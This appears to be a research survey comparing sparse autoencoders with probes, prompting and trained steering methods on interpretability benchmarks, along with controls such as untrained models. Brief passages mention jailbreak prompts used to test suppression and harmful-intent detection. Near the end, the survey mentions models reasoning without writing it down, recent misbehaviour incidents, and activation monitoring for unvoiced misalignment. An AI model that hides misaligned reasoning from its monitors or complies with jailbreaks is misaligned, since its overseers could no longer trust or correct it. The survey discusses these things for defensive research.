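The bag-of-words classifier labels a text only by which words occur in it, without access to the model's activations. Its AUROC of 0.914 shows that vocabulary is enough to detect most of these concepts, even with the hard negatives. An AUROC around 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that a method has found something inside the model.

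The steering scores have a different order. The layer columns are rounded to two decimals:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.239 |
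| SAE | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.157 |

For the prompting row, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, which the tester puts before the request. LoRA and LoReFT are fine-tuning methods that train few parameters. LoRA learns small additions to the weight matrices, and LoReFT learns a small edit to the activations at several layers.

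Choosing SAE latents with labelled data raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to difference-in-means. Bad latent labels therefore explain most of the SAEs' weakness at detection, but the latents chosen this way were no better at steering. Difference-in-means also steered poorly, scoring less than half as much as ReFT-r1, although it was the best method at detection. Apart from prompting, the methods that steered well had all been trained on the outputs they were meant to produce.

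Prompting's lead depends on model size. Prompting and LoReFT both score about 0.71 on the 2B model, but on the 9B model prompting scores 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77. Larger models follow written instructions better, which helps the other methods little or not at all.

### Objections to the comparison

Wu and colleagues concede that the automated labels may be poor. If a label is wrong, the judge checks for a concept that the latent never represented, and the SAE unfairly scores zero. SAE-A partly addresses this problem because it chooses latents without using the labels. It doesn't help when the SAE has no good latent for the concept as the label words it, or when the label describes something obscure.

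A second problem is that Wu and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base 2B model to the instruction-tuned version, whose activations may differ. For the 9B model, however, they had SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version, and these steered no better (0.19 and 0.14, against 0.18 and 0.15 for the 2B model), so the mismatch is very unlikely to be the main cause.

Jørgensen and Hansen also call the prompting baseline arguably unfair, because developers trained the model to follow prompts. That is a good reason not to expect any method to beat prompting, but it does not explain why ReFT-r1 scores more than three times as high as SAEs when both methods add a single direction. The objection also does not matter to someone who only wants to control outputs and can use whatever works. Defenders of SAEs reply that their real use is finding concepts nobody thought to look for, which AxBench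 does not test.

### Latents that detect and latents that produce

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation for the SAE-A result. Some latents respond to patterns in the model's input, others change its output, and few do both. The paper measures the two properties separately.

Both measures begin with the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, the tester gives the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and turns the latent up strongly. Take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction, and let $r$ be its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Then

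$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

A latent for the word "primary" in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with it weakly had no effect, and steering strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. High input scores generally appeared in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third.

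This fits the AxBench pattern, because both the automated labels and SAE-A select latents by when they are active. Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B and dropped latents with low output scores. The lower rows give the scores that Wu and colleagues had reported:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, rerun without filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
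| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE, original AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| ReFT-r1, original AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it did not come from filtering. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 before they removed any latent, and filtering added only 0.083. Filtering did more at layer 20, where it nearly doubled their own unfiltered score. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge caused the initial rise. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, whereas AxBench used GPT-4o-mini.

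The way Arad and colleagues average ratings is another likely cause. They average each rating over five responses and then take the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages. If one response gets 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2, AxBench scores both at zero. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2 and a score of 1.2, although neither response succeeded. For any set of ratings, averaging first gives a score at least as high as AxBench's.

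The filter also removes concepts along with their latents, so the filtered SAEs and the older baselines were not tested on the same concepts. A fair test would rescore ReFT-r1 and LoRA on the remaining concepts. The paper also incorrectly states that SAEs reach 90.7% of the best representation-based method's score at layer 20. Their score of 0.546 is 90.7% of LoRA's score but 87% of ReFT-r1's, which is higher. The experiment does show that, within its own setup, latents with high output scores steer better than the rest.

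### SAEs close to LoRA, on other concepts

Jørgensen and Hansen went further, labelling latents with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and checked how well this predicted each tag. They discarded tags with too few posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag. They tested steering on Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, with 20 instructions per pair and the AxBench ratings.

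On several forums, the average came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, about 0.6. Prompting still scored clearly higher, but the gap nearly vanished on the concept rating alone, so the selected latents usually did bring the topic into the text. However, they made the text less fluent and less responsive to the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model.

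In the rerun by Arad and colleagues, even unfiltered latents scored well above the AxBench figures. But in Jørgensen and Hansen's test, a hundred random latents with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as low as in AxBench, so a more generous evaluation does not explain the improvement. Selected latents also did better than random ones when both kept their original labels. The comparison with LoRA is still rough, because Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on these tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, probably because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

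The two tests also differ in how they choose concepts. AxBench picks a concept first, then tests whether a method can make the model produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen searched many latents and tags for the best-matching pairs. Their results show that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE will have a usable latent for a concept someone needs. They did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the Llama Scope SAEs.

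Differences in how the two studies applied steering probably do not explain the higher scores. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, whereas they chose one per pair. In fact *AxBench* chose the strength separately for each concept and held it constant only while tuning training settings. Jørgensen and Hansen did clamp the latent, which means fixing its strength at a value $\alpha$, where AxBench added to it. With the reconstruction error put back, clamping turns the activation $x$ into

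$$x + (\alpha - f)\,d$$

where $f$ is the latent's original strength. On a token where the latent was inactive, this is the same as adding $\alpha d$. Wu and colleagues had tried clamping too, and it scored lower than addition. Selection and simpler concepts are the likelier reasons for the higher scores.

The output score mattered less than Arad and colleagues' work would suggest. When Jørgensen and Hansen left it out, performance fell only modestly. Sparsity also made little difference. A close match between a latent and a human-made tag seems to account for much of the performance by itself, at least for common topics.

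They also found errors by the judge. When steered with a latent for training, the model filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), and the judge gave the output a concept score of 0. A latent for Spain made the model write code comments in Spanish, which also scored 0. In a small trial, Danish students gave some outputs higher ratings than the judge did, but their ratings did not clearly favour one method. Reading a sample of the zeros would help anyone who reports AxBench scores catch such errors.

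### Later methods on AxBench

Supervised steering has meanwhile moved much closer to prompting. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, changed the training objective. ReFT-r1 learns to imitate responses that contain the concept. Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), learns from pairs: a response $y^c$ with the concept and a response $y$ without it, both to the same instruction. With the steering direction added, training raises

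$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\log p(y^c) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y)$$

where $|y|$ is a response's length, and $\beta^+$ is larger when the unsteered model finds $y^c$ improbable. A second term removes the direction from the activations and rewards the reverse preference, so the same direction can suppress a concept. On Gemma models from 2B to 27B, RePS beat the earlier training objectives and substantially narrowed the gap to prompting without closing it. Suppression is where it has an advantage over prompting: it withstood jailbreak prompts that got the model to ignore a written instruction to avoid the concept.

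HyperSteer, by Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, does catch up. They train a second network, which starts as a copy of the steered model, to read a description of the concept and output a steering direction. The best version also reads the steered model's activations on the current instruction, so it gives a different direction each time. Training used about 16,000 concepts. The scores below are for layer 20:

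| Method | 2B: seen / unseen concepts | 9B: seen / unseen concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 / 0.762 | 1.075 / 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, reads activations | 0.742 / 0.608 | 1.091 / 0.934 |
| HyperSteer, one direction per concept | 0.512 / 0.373 | 0.751 / 0.633 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 / – | 0.630 / – |

A "seen" concept occurred in training, though the instructions were new. HyperSteer and prompting perform equally well on seen concepts, but prompting still does better on unseen ones. The version with one direction per concept does no better than ReFT-r1 on the 2B model, so much of the gain comes from adapting the direction to each instruction. HyperSteer takes a written request and adjusts to its context, which gives it much in common with prompting. Its success is therefore little evidence about whether the model stores each concept along one fixed direction.

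Work on SAE steering has continued to concentrate on choosing latents, although two 2026 papers on the subject did not use AxBench. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steer with a hundred or more latents at once. They found that the usual rule, which picks the latents whose activity differs most between two sets of texts, misses useful ones. When they replaced the lower half of the top 100 with random latents from slightly further down the ranking, some of the random sets worked better. Their method adds latents whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones. It raised success rates on tasks such as detoxification by up to 4.5 percentage points, but often by less than two. In their tests, SAE steering frequently beat a difference-in-means direction, the opposite of the AxBench result. One possible reason is that AxBench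 used a single latent for each concept, and SAEs tend to spread a concept over several. They did not compare their method with prompting.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) try to predict how strongly a tester must push a latent. They looked for the smallest strength that made a model refuse 10 percentage points more requests. Latents with many similar directions in the dictionary needed less strength. The rank correlation was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, −0.29 at layer 20 of the 2B model and about zero in the deepest layer they tested in the 2B model. The relationship helps to rank latents, but testers still have to tune the strength for each one. Khan and colleagues suggest that crowded latents need less strength because pushing one also pushes its neighbours. This could also cause more side effects, which they did not measure.

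## Simple baselines: trained probes, random features and untrained models

A baseline can be a competitor, a control, or both. A competitor is a method for the same job that takes less compute or is more familiar, and comparing against it shows whether the new method is needed. In AxBench, prompting was a competitor, and it steered better than SAEs. A control is a version of the method or the model that cannot contain what the researchers are looking for. If it scores as high as the original, the score is no evidence that the method has found anything. In RAVEL, swapping nothing is a control. The bag-of-words classifier in AxBench is both, since it detects concepts with little compute and has no access to the model.

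Testers need to compare an SAE with controls, such as random features and untrained models, as well as with competing methods, such as trained probes. An SAE may lose to every competitor even though it has found real concepts, or beat them all because of something a control would share.

### Ordinary probes as competitors

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for situations where SAEs should help detect concepts. If latents correspond to concepts, a classifier that uses a few latents should need less data and be more robust than one that uses the whole activation. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page. These tasks later became the sae-probes test in SAEBench. All the probes used the activation at the last token of each text, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE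 probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents, chosen by the same rule as in SAEBench's sparse probing. The baselines were five standard classifiers on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

Training many SAE probes and reporting the best test result will produce some wins by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imitated a practitioner who trains every available probe, picks the one that does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test data. They compared the resulting test AUROC with and without SAE probes among the options.

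With plenty of balanced data, adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. The procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks because it scored best on validation data, which doesn't mean it performed best on test data. When data was scarce (down to two training examples) or one class was rare (down to 5% of examples), the procedure picked SAE probes on up to 40 tasks, but adding them brought no average gain.

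Validation data is unreliable when its labels are wrong or when the test data comes from a different source. Kantamneni and colleagues directly compared one SAE probe with logistic regression under those conditions. The SAE probe had no advantage on average when up to half of the training labels were flipped. It often did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks with shifted test data, such as text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

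Irrelevant latents explain part of that. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. The eight latents in the probe included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for materials used in scientific experiments. When a language model ranked the latents by relevance and the researchers kept only the top one, AUROC on the shifted data rose by 0.024. It rose by 0.052 on another task, but a third task seems to have needed all eight latents.

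In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar finding in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They wanted to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma-2-9B, including prompts with jailbreaks (text that gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse). Some prompts only looked harmful, for instance because they asked how many words a dangerous request contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts whose sources, jailbreaks and disguises differed from those in training.

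A linear probe on the raw activations scored an AUROC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. Single SAE latents could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of this gap. Some of the remaining gap came from the SAE's reconstruction, which lowered a linear probe's AUROC by at most 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones (0.039 after the further training).

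The linear probe's AUROC of 0.999 left almost no room for improvement, so the result shows that SAEs are unnecessary for this task but not how they would perform where linear probes struggle. Smith and colleagues had also used SAEs to clean the data, which complicates the comparison. One of the best latents for separating the two classes responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. Fixing this removed a false clue that the linear probe might otherwise have learned.

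Because of this result and parallel work, including AxBench, the team decided to deprioritise fundamental SAE research "for the moment". Smith and colleagues kept SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring unexplained failures, and said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the main flaws. They also speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. The same group later released Gemma Scope 2, a suite of SAEs and related tools for Google's Gemma 3 models, which is consistent with deprioritising the research without rejecting SAEs.

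### Untrained models as controls

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights and 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, in one version keeping the original token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. They also used the models as they were before training. In another test, they fed a trained model noise in place of its token embeddings, with new noise each time a token occurred.

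Heap and colleagues then scored automated labels for 100 latents per SAE. The judge saw texts with some tokens marked and used the label to decide whether the marks were correct. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while those for the noise input were close to chance. Trained weights had a clearer advantage on the smallest models.

A random network can produce latents with clear labels because the text already has a sparse structure: a passage contains only a few of all possible words and topics. Suppose an input $x$ is a sum of a few directions, the columns of $D$, with strengths $z$ that are mostly near zero, plus some noise $\varepsilon$. An untrained layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$:

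$$x = Dz + \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The result is still a sum of a few directions, now the columns of $WD$, and an SAE can be trained to recover those instead. Real layers are not linear, but in small simulations a non-linear network preserved this structure and sometimes sharpened it. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more in full-size models.

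The latents of trained and random models did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed low, so most latents responded to one token or a handful. Such latents are easy to describe, which may be why they score well.

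Karvonen and colleagues ran the same kind of check for SAEBench on layer 10 of Pythia-1B. SAEs from the trained model scored far higher than SAEs from the untrained model on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly higher on automated interpretability. Their judge had to pick out the passages that activate a latent instead of checking marked tokens, which may explain some of the difference from Heap and colleagues' results. TPP was higher on the untrained model, but Karvonen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this because the probes on the two models started from different levels of accuracy.

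They also trained probes directly on the raw activations, without an SAE, and these reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one. Guessing would score about 50%, so roughly three quarters of the margin above chance required no learning by the model. High accuracy on these tasks mostly reflects which words are in the text, as the bag-of-words result on AxBench also suggests.

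The untrained-model control therefore shows that a high average label score is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned. The differences in spread and probing accuracy suggest that SAEs on trained models find more than single words, and the control does not show otherwise. Heap and colleagues say the same about their own result.

### Random directions as controls

Another control keeps the trained model but randomizes part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which contains the latents' directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave one of these parts random values and prevented or limited its training, while training the rest normally. In the frozen-decoder version, the directions stay random. In the frozen-encoder version, each latent responds to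 a random pattern, and training can adjust only its threshold and decoder direction. In the soft-frozen version, training can change the random directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and a width of 73,728. The table gives results at L0 values of 160 and above. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures.

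| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretability (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | about 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The closest matches to trained SAEs come mostly from the soft-frozen decoder, which training can still change substantially, so Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that the controls match trained SAEs on all the standard metrics. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation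 space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore align with a real concept much more closely than a random direction typically would. The soft-frozen decoder's good scores show that SAEs can do well while staying fairly close to where they started, but they don't show that learning is unnecessary.

The fully frozen versions are better controls, provided the tester freezes the part that the metric measures. Chanin's shuffling test showed that sparse probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents are active. An encoder can still learn this when the decoder is frozen, so the frozen-decoder version's sparse probing score of 0.70 is unsurprising.

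The frozen encoder is the relevant control for sparse probing and automated interpretability. It scores 0.65 in sparse probing, the same as Karvonen and colleagues got from single neurons at this layer. The trained SAE scores 0.05 higher, which exceeds Chanin's threshold for a reliable difference but is small for a test of whether the SAE has learned anything. The difference is clearer in automated interpretability, where only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 and the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

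On RAVEL, random directions achieve between a third and a half of the trained SAE's gain over the score of about 0.5 for doing nothing. Learned directions score higher than random ones, but a score of 0.6 is not evidence that the directions were learned. Testers who adopt these controls should run both fully frozen versions and report the gap between their scores and the SAE's, not just the SAE's score.

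Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether good reconstruction indicates that an SAE has found the right directions, using artificial data with 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three designs 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while a BatchTopK SAE with an explained variance of about 0.67 recovered three of the 3,200. In this setting, good reconstruction was almost no evidence that an SAE had found the right directions. Recovery may be easier or harder on real activations, because real concepts, unlike the artificial directions, do not occur independently of one another.

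### The reply that SAEs are for discovery

Defenders of SAEs have a general answer to the lost competitions. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give its fullest statement. Their argument has four steps:

1. The tests that SAEs have lost, such as concept detection and steering, begin with a concept that the tester has already named.
2. For a named concept there are good alternatives. One can label examples and train a probe, or ask for the concept in a prompt.
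3. These alternatives cannot list concepts that nobody thought to ask about. An SAE learns thousands without labels, and a researcher can then pick out those that answer the question.
4. Mistakes by an SAE matter less in this use, because the researcher can check each suggested concept directly against the data.

They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have picked it out in advance, even if the concept is familiar. For example, everyone understands surprise, but a researcher may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

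The claim about past tests is accurate, and it also applies to RAVEL and most of SAEBench. SAEs lose to trained probes at detection because a probe can use all the information in the activation. A latent is computed from the activation, so it cannot contain more information about the text, and the DeepMind results show that some useful information is lost in the process.

The evidence that SAEs are good at discovery is thinner. The best of it comes from Movva and colleagues, who looked for concepts that predict an outcome, such as how much engagement a headline gets. They trained an SAE on text embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise whole texts), kept the latents that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model, topic modelling, counting short phrases, or using the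 embeddings without an SAE, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. However, the study was about patterns in text, not how a language model works.

For discoveries about language models themselves, Peng and colleagues rely on work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who used methods closely related to SAEs. After a model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and experiments that changed the activations supported this. The finding is impressive, and few people would have thought to train a probe for it. But Peng and colleagues cite no comparison with another method of discovery, so the finding shows that such methods can lead to discoveries, not that they are the best way to make them.

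The main answer to this argument is that discovery methods also need to be compared with baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find false clues and wrong labels in their datasets, which is discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense. They then got similar results without SAEs, for instance by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe. Their blog post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which promising SAE results disappeared once they had looked hard for a strong baseline. However, a problem is easier to find with simple methods when one already knows it exists. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes.

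Direct checking is also more reliable for some claims than for others. If a latent suggests that surprising headlines get more clicks, data on new headlines can show whether that is true, regardless of where the idea came from. Showing that a language model uses a concept requires intervening on the model, because SAEs fitted to untrained networks also produce latents with convincing labels. A fair test of discovery would let each method propose the same number of concepts, check them all on new data or by intervention, and include suggestions from a frozen or untrained control.

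Peng and colleagues also acknowledge the possible objection that the most important problems involve known concepts. Detecting harmful requests is one such problem, and ordinary probes already do it well. Finding out why a model did something unexpected is closer to discovering unknown concepts.

Large interpretability teams now work on both kinds of problem. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how the DeepMind team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. Anthropic's team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year it has turned towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

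Lindsey's reasons concern the models. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems, and recent incidents of misbehaviour need investigating. The team now concentrates on monitoring activations for signs of misalignment that a model does not put into words, and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Anthropic still does some work on SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June included a project on SAEs that average over a whole conversation turn.
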